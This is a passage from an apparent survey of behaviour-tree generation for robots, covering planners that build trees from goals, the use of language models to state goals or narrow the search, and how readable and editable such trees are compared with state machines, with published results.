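Suppose the battery is at 23% and the bread is in the pantry. BreadOnTable? fails, so the planner looks for an action that makes it true and finds PlaceOnTable!. It replaces the failed condition with a fallback. The fallback begins with the same condition, followed by a sequence of the action's preconditions and the action itself:

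```
Sequence
├─ BatteryAtLeast20%?
└─ Fallback
   ├─ BreadOnTable?
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ HoldingBread?
      └─ PlaceOnTable!
```

On the next tick, `HoldingBread?` fails, and the planner replaces it with a fallback node containing `HoldingBread?` and `PickFromPantry!`. `PickFromPantry!` has no preconditions, so the robot sets off for the pantry.

The battery check is still a bare condition because it hasn't failed yet. When the charge drops to 19%, the check fails, the whole tree returns failure, and the planner replaces the check with a fallback that contains Charge!. The tree is then identical to the hand-written bread tree. This method always produces the "Make sure X" pattern that Ögren and Sprague recommend to human designers. If several actions can make a condition true, the planner puts them all in the same fallback, so the robot can try another when one fails.

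New branches can clash with old ones. In an example from Colledanchise and colleagues, a robot is carrying a cube when a sphere blocks its path. Moving the sphere requires an empty hand, but the tree only checks the path once the robot is holding the cube. The planner solves this by moving the new subtree to the left, where it has priority. The robot then puts the cube down, clears the path and picks the cube up again. The method assumes that the subtrees can be put in some order that avoids clashes.

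*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren, calls the approach PA-BT, short for planning and acting. Two later tools also build on backward chaining. *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) presents BETR-XP-LLM, and *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) presents BETR-GUI.

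### What a planner can guarantee

Reordering doesn't fix every clash. *BT Expansion* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move a big box into a free area while a small box stands in its way. There are two free areas, and the big box fits in only one of them. The older method puts the small box in that one, which clears the way but leaves the big box with nowhere to go. Reordering doesn't help here because the planner should never have chosen that action.

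The mistake arises because the older method handles each precondition separately. BT Expansion keeps them together. To achieve a set of conditions $c$, it considers only actions that contribute to $c$ and make nothing in $c$ false. For each such action $a$, it works out what must hold beforehand:

$$c_a = \text{pre}(a) \cup (c \setminus \text{add}(a)),$$

where $\text{pre}(a)$ is the action's preconditions and $\text{add}(a)$ is what it makes true. In words, this is everything the action needs, plus everything in $c$ that the action doesn't supply. Moving the big box needs a clear way and a free big area. Putting the small box in the big area would clear the way but make "big area free" false, so the planner rejects it and uses the other area.

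Cai and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound (any tree it returns reaches the goal from the starting state in finite time) and complete (it finds a solution if one exists). The tree also works from other states, so if somebody puts the small box back, the robot clears it away again without a new plan.

Both proofs assume that every action finishes, that its preconditions hold while it runs, and that it has exactly the effects listed in its description. PickFromPantry! has no preconditions in the table above, so a planner would rely on it even if the pantry were empty. *CABTO* (2026) gives each action two descriptions, one of its intended effect and one of what the robot's control software actually does. The two agree in a well-designed system, but the planner uses only the intended effect and cannot check whether they do. It also cannot check whether the goal is the one the user had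 in mind, so that part is left to the language model.

### Turning a request into a goal

*LLM-BT* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gets the goal from a list of steps. ChatGPT receives the user's request and a map of the objects that a 3D camera has recognised, and writes the steps the robot should take. A smaller language model picks out the keywords. A program then looks up each action in a hand-written library and replaces it with a condition that holds once the action is done, so BreadOnTable? would replace "place the bread on the table". A sequence of these conditions forms the starting tree, which an algorithm close to that of Colledanchise and colleagues expands while the robot works.

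They tested the system in simulation on two kinds of task, each with 100 requests from people who weren't robotics professionals. In every run they deliberately caused a failure, such as an object falling from the gripper.

| Outcome | Cargo sorting | Household service |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote the wrong steps | 10 | 16 |
| The parser misread the steps | 2 | 6 |
| The tree expansion failed | 1 | 0 |
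| Task completed | 87 | 77 |

The planning step failed once in 165 attempts. Nearly all the other failures happened earlier, while the system was working out what the user wanted. The published figures don't explain one household failure. Zhou and colleagues blame ChatGPT's errors on unclear requests. They didn't count failures of the robot's skills or of object recognition, so the success totals are higher than a real robot would achieve.

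A list of steps is a roundabout way to state a goal. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Intent Understanding and Optimal Behavior Planning for Behavior Tree Generation*, have the model write the goal directly as a logical formula. Their robot is a café waiter. If a customer asks for a clean table and a coffee or tea, the goal is

$$\neg \text{Dirty}(\text{Table}) \land (\text{On}(\text{Coffee}, \text{Table}) \lor \text{On}(\text{Tea}, \text{Table})),$$

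where $\neg$ means "not", $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". A program checks that the formula is well formed and mentions only conditions and objects that exist in the café. If it finds an error, the model tries again, up to five times.

The planner, OBTEA (Optimal Behavior Tree Expansion Algorithm), splits the formula into two alternatives, a clean table with coffee or a clean table with tea. It works backwards from each one, as BT Expansion does, but it assigns every action a cost and always extends the lowest-cost plan so far, so the first plan to reach the current situation has the lowest possible cost. It then puts the subtrees for the alternatives under one fallback, in order of increasing cost. On 100 café goals, the resulting plans had costs about 45% lower than BT Expansion's. Much as before, the tree is guaranteed to reach the goal at the lowest cost, provided every alternative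 is reachable from the starting state.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well GPT-3.5 wrote the goals, with five examples in the prompt:

| Requests | Valid formula | Correct goal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy (one condition) | 100% | 90.7% |
| 30 medium (two conditions) | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| 40 hard (three conditions) | 96.0% | 65.0% |

Over the whole set, about 98% of the formulas were valid but only 78% were correct. For roughly one request in five, the model wrote a formula that passed every automatic check but didn't match the request, and the planner would have built a sound, cost-optimal tree for the wrong goal. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model should do much better. The table still suggests that the remaining errors are likely to be valid formulas with the wrong meaning, because validation does so little to catch them.

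### Using the model to narrow the search

Planners of this kind slow down badly as the number of possible actions grows. RobotHow, a collection of household tasks with 126 objects, has 7,338 possible actions because each type of action can apply to many objects. OBTEA took over an hour per task on RobotHow. Most of those actions are irrelevant to any given request, and a language model can usually tell which ones.

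In *HBTP* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the language model receives the task and names the relevant objects and types of action, along with a likely sequence of actions. The planner discards everything else and searches the suggested sequence first by giving its actions a near-zero penalty. If the search fails or takes too long, the model gets the three longest partial plans and a list of what it left out, and tries again. The method's earlier name seems to have been HOBTEA, for Heuristic Optimal Behavior Tree Expansion Algorithm.

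With GPT-4o mini as the model and 50 tasks in each setting, the planner found a tree this often:

| Setting | Possible actions | No feedback | Up to three rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWaiter (café) | 174 | 92.0% | 99.3% |
| VirtualHome | 480 | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| RobotHow, reduced | 155 | 74.0% | 84.7% |
| RobotHow | 7,338 | 52.7% | 83.3% |

In the full RobotHow setting, the model cut the 7,338 actions to about 14, and planning took 0.03 seconds, presumably not counting the wait for the model's reply.

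This division of labour limits the damage a model can do. If the action descriptions are right, any tree the planner returns reaches the goal, because the planner has verified every link in the chain. The method is not complete, though, because the planner may find nothing if the model leaves out an action the task needs, as in the 17% of RobotHow tasks that remained unsolved. The robot can then report failure, which is much easier to deal with than running the wrong tree.

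It's less clear that the job needs a language model. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *BTPG*, a benchmark for these planners, replaced the model's advice with a simple estimate that a program computes from the action descriptions. It counts how many steps each condition is from the starting state, on the pretence that no action ever undoes anything. They called this version UHBTP. On RobotHow, it ran out of time less often than HBTP, but its trees were enormous:

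| Planner | Tasks that ran out of time | Average tree size |
|---|---|---|
| BT Expansion | 68.5% | 3,515 |
| OBTEA | 47.0% | 153 |
| HBTP | 39.0% | 63 |
| UHBTP | 22.0% | 3,079 |

The sizes probably cover only the tasks that each planner finished, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the gap between 63 and 3,079 is far too big for that to explain, and it matters to anyone who has to read the trees. HBTP's trees are still long for tasks that took the robot fewer than four actions on average. Much of the rest of each tree handles situations that may never come up.

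*MRBTP* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the planner to teams of robots. If a humanoid robot can make a fruit salad but can't unpack the fruit, the planner adds the unpacking to the tree of a four-legged robot that can. The language model is optional, and suggests useful sequences of actions for the planner to turn into subtrees in advance.

### Searching over whole trees

Unlike backward chaining, genetic programming doesn't need a description of every action's effects, as long as a simulator can run the trees. It creates new trees from a population by swapping parts between two trees or making random changes to one, then keeps the trees that score best and repeats the process.

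The starting population is normally random. Kobilov and Lan (2025), in *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming*, have GPT-4o write it, from the request, a list of the robot's skills and pictures of the room. A program rejects trees with invalid nodes, and another check rejects those that score too low. The score is

$$J = R - (\alpha \lVert s_d - s \rVert^2 + \beta b + \gamma T + \delta P).$$

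$R$ is the reward for picking up a cube (50 points) and placing it (100). The terms in brackets penalise the distance between the final state $s$ and the desired state $s_d$, the number of nodes $b$, the running time $T$ and the probability of failure $P$. In the experiments $\delta$ was zero, so the last penalty had no effect.

Kobilov and Lan ran the method, which they call LLM-GP-BT, ten times on each of two simulated tasks that involved carrying a cube between tables. On average, it reached the best score after far fewer new trees than the same algorithm with a random start. Even 15 trees from GPT-4o led to faster progress than 30 random ones. This held when they made actions fail at random, including up to 40% of attempts to pick up the cube.

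The request has little influence here because the scoring function defines success, and engineers had already written that function for moving a cube to a particular place. If GPT-4o misunderstood the request, evolution would still favour trees that came closer to the engineers' goal. However, a different kind of task would need a different scoring function.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT*, give the language model a much larger role. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Li and colleagues did to generate training trees. It starts from a plain sequence, and each step of the search makes one change to the behaviour tree, such as adding a fallback or a condition. To decide which version $v'$ of the current tree $v$ to explore next, it calculates

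$$\text{UCB}(v') = \frac{Q(v')}{N(v')} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(v)}{N(v')}}.$$

$Q$ is a version's total score so far and $N$ is the number of visits to it. The first term is therefore larger for versions that have scored well, and the second is larger for those the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The language model proposes the changes and scores the trees. It rates each tree from −2 to 2 on seven criteria, including correctness, safety and interpretability, and the weighted average replaces a simulated run. The finished trees completed 33 of 40 simulated household tasks when the model had full information about the surroundings and 30 when it didn't. The best alternative, a prompt with one example and an expert's demonstration, completed 28 and 26. Wang and colleagues' method doesn't use a demonstration, and no alternative without one completed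 more than 17.

That is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a high safety score is only the model's rating of the tree. Wang and colleagues also report that language models rated their trees favourably more often than the alternatives, but this is weak evidence because the search had selected for trees that a language model rated favourably.

### Reviewing a goal instead of a tree

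When a language model writes a tree directly, a mistake can be in any condition or in the order of any two children, so a reviewer has to read the whole tree. If a backward-chaining planner builds the tree, the reviewer mostly checks the goal and the action descriptions instead. The goal is about one line long. The descriptions are longer, but an engineer can check them once and reuse them for every later task.

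A planner can't make some mistakes if the action descriptions are right. The model that Adami and colleagues fine-tuned switched on a suction cup before the arm had touched anything, which a planner wouldn't do if the description listed contact with the object as a precondition. The tree's structure is also the same every time, so a reader can trace any action back to the goal. In the bread tree, PickFromPantry! is there to satisfy HoldingBread?, the condition at the head of its fallback, and that condition is there because PlaceOnTable! requires it.

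The descriptions take the most work. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* points out that formalising this knowledge takes substantial engineering effort and that some of it will always be missing. In LLM-BT, engineers have to write a new entry by hand for each new kind of action. LLM-BT's trees also grow while the robot is running, so nobody can approve the final tree in advance. BTGenBot-2 has a similar problem when it rewrites a failed subtree, but a language model writes the new part, whereas every addition in LLM-BT comes from a library that people can inspect beforehand.

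The goal needs the closest attention, because the planner will faithfully carry out a wrong one. In one of Chen and colleagues' hard requests, a customer at table three wants yogurt and a warm setting on the air conditioning, and adds: "If there is no yogurt, coffee is fine." A reasonable goal would be

$$(\text{On}(\text{Yogurt}, \text{Table3}) \lor \text{On}(\text{Coffee}, \text{Table3})) \land \neg \text{Low}(\text{ACTemperature}).$$

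If the model swapped the "and" and the "or", the goal would be to bring both yogurt and coffee, or to keep the air conditioning warm. If it was already warm, the tree would return success at the first tick and the robot would bring nothing. The formula would still pass validation, and the planner's guarantee would still hold. Someone who can read logic might spot the error in seconds, but a café customer probably wouldn't. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether reviewers catch wrong goals.

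Even the reasonable version drops the request's preference for yogurt over coffee. OBTEA puts the alternative that takes less effort first, so if that is coffee, the robot will bring coffee even when there is yogurt in the fridge.

Goals like these also describe only the final state. "Don't let the battery run out" applies to the whole run, but the robot could reach a final state with bread on the table and a charged battery by delivering the bread first and charging afterwards. The method of Colledanchise and colleagues puts the goal conditions into the root sequence in the order they are listed. If a language model lists the bread first, the tree won't check the battery until the bread is on the table. The planner can't detect this problem because its action descriptions leave out the power used in driving to the pantry.

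## What it means for a tree to be readable

A person could find that last mistake by reading the tree. The bread subtree is to the left of the battery subtree. If the battery is at 5% and the loaf is in the pantry, BreadOnTable? fails, HoldingBread? fails and the tick reaches PickFromPantry!, so the robot sets off with an almost empty battery.

When people call a behaviour tree readable, they may mean that a person can predict the next action from it, understand one subtree without studying the rest, or tell what the whole tree is for. A policy can be readable in one of these senses but not in another.

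### Predicting, taking apart and seeing the purpose

In a 2018 essay on interpretability, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts makes sense by itself. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues divide simulatability into the effort of working out a single action and the effort of reading the entire policy. To estimate both without human readers, they rewrote each policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it filled.

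A large decision tree can be quick to trace even if it is too big to read in full, because choosing an action means following only one branch. A behaviour tree has some of the same advantage. At tick 3 of the bread example, the tree ticks only two of its six leaves. But a fallback may tick many failing children before it reaches one that works, so tracing a single tick through a tree of 3,000 nodes could still take a while. Lipton thought a small neural network can be easier to read through than a very deep tree.

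One of Kohler and colleagues' examples shows how little prediction can tell a reader about purpose. It is a policy for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The policy computes three scores from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, and chooses the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{push left} &= 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575 \\ \text{do nothing} &= -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630 \\ \text{push right} &= -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

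Anyone with a calculator can predict what the car will do. At position −0.5 with velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. With velocity −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. After a few more sums, a reader might realise that the car pushes whichever way it is already rolling to build up enough speed for the climb. The formulas don't make this obvious, and a number like −30.830 means nothing on its own.

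A behaviour tree is much easier to understand one part at a time. The battery fallback means "charge if the battery is below 20%" wherever it appears, and a reader can check it without knowing about the bread task. But a subtree only shows what the robot does while that subtree has control, and the reader has to look further left in the tree to find out when it loses control. Someone who reads only the bread subtree would conclude that the robot always finishes placing the loaf, when the battery fallback can interrupt it.

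Lipton's two terms don't quite cover a tree's purpose. Readers infer it partly from the names of the leaves and partly from the structure, especially in a backward-chained tree, where the goal conditions sit directly under the root. If someone renamed every leaf "Node1", "Node2" and so on without changing the code behind them, the robot would behave as before, but few readers could say what the tree was for. A tree with a clear purpose can still be wrong, as GPT-4.1's tidy but badly ordered trees in the ORDER experiments show.

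### The tree people read is the tree that runs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes between a model that is inherently interpretable and an explanation added to a black box afterwards. She argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case would amount to the same model and make the black box unnecessary. So a simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and its readers may not know where.

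Researchers who explain neural network policies often measure this error. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the behaviour of a trained network, and defines the fidelity of the result as

$$F = \frac{\text{states in which the simple model and the network choose the same action}}{\text{all states compared}}.$$

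In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the decision tree played better than the network, so the tree must sometimes have made different choices. A person who studied it was therefore not learning exactly how the network played.

When a robot runs a behaviour tree, the two policies in the formula are the same object, so the fidelity is 1 by definition. The robot checks the conditions in the order a person reads them. Other simple models also have this advantage if they replace the network instead of explaining it. Kohler and colleagues found that replacing the network needn't reduce performance. On Atari games, decision trees tended to score better than the other simple policies they tried, including small neural networks.

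If a language model controlled the bread robot directly, it could write "The battery is low, so I will charge" before each command to charge. That sentence would be easier to read than any tree, but the same network would produce both the sentence and the command, and nothing in its design would guarantee that the stated reason led to the command. The model might send the robot to the charger because of some other detail in its input and still write the same sentence. In the behaviour tree, the tick can reach Charge! only if BatteryAtLeast20%? fails.

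This guarantee covers only the switching logic, not the code inside the leaves or any text that accompanies the tree. It holds only if the reader knows how the library treats each node, including which nodes have memory. If a language model writes a tree and a paragraph describing it, the paragraph is an explanation in Rudin's sense, and a reviewer who approves the paragraph hasn't reviewed the policy.

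### What readability costs in expressiveness

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, define readability as a close match between a policy's visual structure and the behaviour it produces. They borrow the idea from Edsger Dijkstra, who argued in 1968 that programs with GOTO commands are hard to follow because the order of the text no longer matches the order of events. Biggar and colleagues show that behaviour trees have this match only if they store nothing.

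They treat a policy as a function that chooses an action from everything it has received so far. At each tick it gets an input $x_i$, which records the conditions that hold and the values that the actions return. In general, its choice at tick $n$ is $f(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_n)$. They call a policy reactive if only the latest input matters:

$$f(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_n) = r(x_n).$$

A tree with no memory and no blackboard variables is always reactive. This makes it easy to read, because the reader can work out each tick without knowing what came before. But the lack of memory also rules out some simple behaviours, such as "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever". If the robot starts with A, and the inputs later return to what they were at the start, the tree has to choose A again. A state machine with two states can produce this behaviour.

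Nodes with memory extend what a tree can do, but they still fall short of a state machine:

$$\text{trees that store nothing} \subset \text{trees with memory nodes} \subset \text{trees with variables} = \text{state machines}$$

The symbol $\subset$ means that everything on its left can also be built with what is on its right, but not the reverse. Memory nodes fall short because they reset when they return success or failure. Biggar and colleagues describe a small state machine that must keep its place after an action fails. In the corresponding tree, the failure travels up to the root and resets every memory node on the way, so the next tick starts again from the left. They also allow a decorator that never resets and returns success forever once its child has succeeded. This doesn't help because the machine can cycle through its states any number of times, and after enough cycles each of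 these decorators always returns the same result.

Variables remove the limit. To imitate any state machine, a designer stores the machine's current state on the blackboard and gives the tree one branch per state. For the bread robot, leaving out the "done" state, the tree would look like this:

```
Fallback
├─ Sequence
│  ├─ ModeIsCharging?
│  └─ ChargeAndSetNextMode!
├─ Sequence
│  ├─ ModeIsPicking?
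│  └─ PickAndSetNextMode!
└─ Sequence
   ├─ ModeIsPlacing?
   └─ PlaceAndSetNextMode!
```

Each action runs its skill and writes the next mode to the blackboard. The result is a valid behaviour tree, but it loses most of the benefits of the notation. Only one mode holds at a time, so the branches could be in any order and left no longer means higher priority. The picking branch doesn't show when the robot picks anything, and the reader can't tell whether placing can follow charging without opening the code inside the leaves. A drawing of the original state machine would show all of this as arrows. Biggar and colleagues compare the construction to an old proof that programmers can replace every GOTO with loops, if-statements and extra variables, and Donald Knuth said of programs converted this way that "we've actually lost all the structure".

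Their other examples are closer to what a designer or a language model might write without thinking. One is the rule "if have opened door, walk through". A person who sees the robot in front of an open door can't predict whether it will go through, because that depends on whether the robot opened the door itself. Testing "if door is open" instead would solve this, as long as the robot doesn't need to know who opened it. A rule that tests a mode is easy to follow if the mode is a physical switch on the robot, and much harder if it is a number that an earlier action set. A rule about unexplored regions is readable only if the person can also see the robot's map.

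The bread robot has the same trade-off. Giving the battery fallback memory stops the chattering but makes the robot less predictable, because a person who sees the battery at 50% and the loaf in the gripper can no longer tell whether the robot will place the loaf or carry on charging.

Because many tasks need stored information, Biggar and colleagues suggest keeping it in a separate state machine that switches between modes, with a behaviour tree for each mode. Iovino and colleagues describe earlier work with a similar design, in which people used the top-level state machine to control which mode was active.

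### The case for state machines

Iovino and colleagues point out that an operator who knows the current state of a state machine can follow its outgoing arrows and see every possible next action. In a behaviour tree, any tick can interrupt the current action and pass control to a distant branch, so they expect operators to need more training. Some software makes a tree easier to follow by colouring its nodes during the run, with yellow for running, green for success and red for failure.

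This seems to contradict the view of Biggar and colleagues that trees are readable precisely because every tick starts afresh, but the two papers address different questions. A reader who knows the state of the world can work out what the robot will do by checking a tree's conditions in order. The arrows of a state machine are more useful for working out what the robot might do next, given what it is doing now. A safety engineer reviewing a policy in advance will mostly ask about states of the world, while a person standing next to the robot is more likely to want to know what comes next.

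For a short task, the choice between a behaviour tree and a state machine hardly matters until something goes wrong. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) describes a ball-fetching mission in both notations, and the two versions look much alike, with a step for finding the ball, a group of steps for picking it up and a step for placing it. But if the ball rolls away while the robot is trying to grasp it, a tree without memory fails its "Ball Close" condition on the next tick and sends the robot after the ball. In the paper's state machine, a designer would have to add a transition from grasping back to approaching.

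Such arrows pile up as tasks grow, which is why Iovino and colleagues prefer trees for larger tasks. They measured readability by counting the nodes and connecting lines in each diagram:

| Task | Behaviour tree | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 27 | 24 |
| Fetch one cube, recharge when low | 35 | 32 |
| Fetch one cube, recharge when low, dock at the end | 41 | 38 |
| Find and fetch five cubes, dock at the end | 153 | 114 |
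| Find and fetch five cubes, recharge when low, dock at the end | 159 | 140 |

By this count, the state machine is the simpler diagram every time, so the measure doesn't support their preference. Their other arguments are better. In the largest task, the state machine has 115 arrows between 25 states, and many of them have to cross. The tree has 79 lines between 80 nodes, and each node except the root has exactly one line from above. A reader can also collapse a subtree into a single node and ignore its contents, which is difficult in a state machine because arrows lead in and out of every part. None of these comparisons included tests with readers.

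### What practitioners say

For *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) asked people who work with robots about behaviour trees. Their manuscript is still under review, and they warn that the results may change. One of them visited a team at a Swedish car maker every week for three months and helped to introduce behaviour trees for a robot arm that collects parts for assembly. The team had been using a planner that produced state machines. Its safety expert had found the logic behind the planner's decisions hard to follow, which made it difficult to assess risks and discuss them with other teams. She found trees easier to understand than the old tool and state machines, but harder to start programming with. Part of the improvement may have come from having a picture, since the old tool's graphical display no longer worked and the behaviour tree library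 the team chose came with a visual editor.

Ghzouli and colleagues then surveyed 34 practitioners, 23 of them from industry. Not everyone answered every question:

| Topic | Positive | Neutral or no effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees make decision logic easier to read | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Effect on understanding of the robot's missions | 72% | 17% | 10% |
| Effect on communication between the people involved | 57% | 43% | 0% |
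| Trees cope well as systems become more complex | 48% | 32% | 19% |

The three people (10%) who reported worse understanding gave reasons related to experience with state machines or to introducing trees to a new audience. Even some supporters said trees take time to learn. One wrote that "it takes a while to rewire your brain" and that large trees can be intimidating, especially if they are too detailed.

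Choosing how much detail to show in a tree is a common problem. A tree can have a single leaf for moving to a station, or separate leaves for looking up the station's position, planning a path and driving there. Survey respondents called this kind of decision difficult in about 84% of answers, and their preferences were split, with 38% leaning towards more detail, 34% towards a moderate amount and 28% towards less. The car maker's team found that even a short sequence with a few alternatives led to an explosion of branches. One survey respondent felt that a very detailed tree obscures the logic, and preferred a few high-level nodes. Using fewer nodes makes the tree easier to take in, but moves more of the policy into code that the tree doesn't show.

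Another respondent's practical rule was to match each leaf to a command that the robot's software already offers. If the navigation software has a command for driving to a position, the tree should have exactly one leaf for it. A language model needs a similar rule. In Cao and Lee's experiments, the example in the prompt strongly influenced how finely the model divided a task, so whoever picks the example also helps decide how much detail a reader will see.

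Large trees caused a different problem. The respondent who found them intimidating thought that state machines with nested states probably cope better with growth because their parts are more self-contained. In a tree, a designer working deep in one branch may still have to keep track of conditions on the other side. This is the bread subtree's problem on a larger scale, and it suggests that being able to read one subtree at a time helps less as the number of possible interruptions grows.

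The survey excluded anyone who had not worked with behaviour trees, so these opinions come from people who had used them and may have chosen to. About two-thirds had never used an algorithm to generate or change a tree, and only one mentioned language models, so most were judging trees that they or their colleagues had built by hand. Someone who built a tree already knows what it is for, but a reviewer who receives one from a language model has to work that out and may get it wrong.

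Newcomers are less enthusiastic. *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017) found that novices could program a robot effectively with behaviour trees but had trouble understanding what the robot would do and why. Participants in the evaluation of BETR-GUI struggled with fallback nodes in particular. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which end users worked with both notations. They rated both above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension, and rated state machines very slightly higher than behaviour trees for comprehension and usability. Each notation came with its own editor, so the ratings partly reflect the software.

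### Testing whether people understand

In a direct test of readability, people would read a policy and predict what the agent will do in a given situation. Researchers already run such tests on other kinds of policy. In the SILVER study, 30 people inferred a decision tree's next action in Ms. Pac-Man, and the researchers recorded how long they took. *ReShap* (2026) uses a similar task with Atari games. Its participants also watch clips of an agent playing and rate how much they trust it, but they can do that without reading the policy.

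The same test would suit behaviour trees with a few changes. The participants in the SILVER study had training in reinforcement learning, but the reviewer of a household robot's tree may have none. Decision trees have no running value and no memory, so a fair test of behaviour trees would need to include an interrupted action and a tree whose next action depends on earlier events. It should also include trees with mistakes in them, since a reviewer's job is to find those.

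A cheaper approach is to let language models stand in for the readers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe a program in ordinary English, without going through it line by line. A second copy of the model, which saw only the description, tried to write the program again. A third checked the description for programming jargon, to stop the first from simply dictating the code. The score is the average similarity $B$ between the behaviour of each program $\pi$ and its reconstruction $\pi'$:

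$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\pi} B(\pi, \pi').$$

The second model gets five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues tested this on 20 computer-generated policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. They then made the programs harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on how the policies played. For comparison, they also measured how closely each original program resembled another one from the same set, picked at random:

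| Compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 94% | 84% |
| Reconstruction after adding 10 useless lines | 87% | 71% |
| Reconstruction after adding 23 useless lines | 73% | 49% |
| Another program picked at random | 73% | 62% |

With 23 useless lines, the description was no better than picking another program at random. Newer models would surely do better, but people who read generated trees can face a similar problem. Planners can produce trees with a great many branches for situations that never arise, and a branch that never runs makes a tree harder to understand in much the same way as a useless line of code.

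The score has limits as a measure of human understanding. Bashir and colleagues note that a language model may know more or less about a subject than the intended readers, and they regard studies with people as the gold standard. The score also only compares behaviour in the situations the test covers. In one of their examples, the original program gave priority to training workers, but the reconstruction left out the code for this. The two still played identically, because early in the game the player couldn't afford anything else. Two versions of the bread tree, one with a `ReactiveSequence` at the root and one with a plain `Sequence`, would also match perfectly in any test where the battery stayed charged.

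## What it means for a tree to be editable

Changing that plain `Sequence` to a `ReactiveSequence` is a one-word edit, but it determines whether the robot goes to the charger in time. A tree is editable if a person can make an intended change in one place and foresee its effects. Making the change is easy in a behaviour tree, because a small change in behaviour usually needs only a small change in the text. Foreseeing the effects is harder, because they also depend on which nodes have memory and on the code inside the leaves.

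### Why a change can stay in one place

A subtree returns only success, failure or running to its parent. An engineer could replace PickFromPantry! with twenty nodes that open the door, find the loaf and grasp it, and PlaceOnTable! would still receive the tick as soon as they succeeded. Roboticists call this modularity.

*On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines modularity exactly. It represents a policy as a graph with one node per leaf. Arrows labelled "success" and "failure" lead from each leaf to the leaf that gets the tick next. A group of leaves is a module if every arrow from outside enters at the same leaf and all the arrows that leave with the same label go to the same place. The rest of the policy can then treat the group as a single leaf. In a behaviour tree, the modules correspond to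 the subtrees. For example, the two battery leaves of the bread tree form a module. The tick enters it at BatteryAtLeast20? and, on success, moves on to BreadOnTable?.

To measure how tangled a policy is, they borrow cyclomatic complexity from software engineering:

$$a + s - n + 1,$$

where $a$ is the number of arrows, $n$ the number of nodes and $s$ the number of nodes with no outgoing arrow. The bread tree has six leaves, seven arrows and one such end node, so its value is 3. Biggar and colleagues then collapse each module into a single node and measure the pieces separately. The highest value among the pieces is the policy's essential complexity. Every piece of the bread tree is a straight line, which gives 1, the lowest possible value. They prove that the same is true of any tree made of sequences and fallbacks without memory, and this is what researchers mean when they call behaviour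 trees optimally modular.

Another of their results is more useful to someone with an edit to make. Suppose a tree meets a specification, and an engineer replaces one subtree with another. Let $\varphi$ stand for what a subtree guarantees about the world once it has control. The tree still meets the specification if

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}}, \qquad F_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{old}}, \qquad \varphi_{\text{new}} \models \varphi_{\text{old}}.$$

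The new subtree must succeed and fail in the same states as the old one, and guarantee at least as much. A better grasping routine for PickFromPantry! might qualify, and a reviewer could then approve it without reading the rest of the tree. But people often edit a tree because they want a subtree to stop failing in some situation, and the result doesn't cover those edits.

### Counting the work

Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022), in *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, estimated how much work an edit takes by counting the nodes and connecting lines that a programmer has to add, remove or change. To make a cube-fetching robot recharge when its battery is low, the programmer creates four nodes (a new root sequence, a fallback, a condition and an action) and draws four lines to connect them. The equivalent state machine also needs eight changes. These are a new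 state, a transition from that state to itself, one to the idle state, and one from each of the five existing states. The later comparison by Iovino and colleagues added more cases:

| Edit | Behaviour tree | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 |
| Try a safer route if the usual one fails | 2 | 4 |
| Dock at the end | 8 | 5 |
| Recharge when low | 8 | 8 |
| Recharge when low, in the five-cube task | 6 | 26 |

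For small tasks the tree has no clear advantage. But as the last row shows, the work of adding a recharge behaviour to a state machine grows with the number of states. The count leaves out some of that work, because each state has its own code for deciding when to switch, and the programmer has to change that code too. Priorities are also easier to change in a tree. If the robot also has an emergency shutdown and its owner wants to change whether shutdown or recharging comes first, the programmer only has to swap two subtrees. In a state machine, the programmer has to edit the code in every state and could easily miss one.

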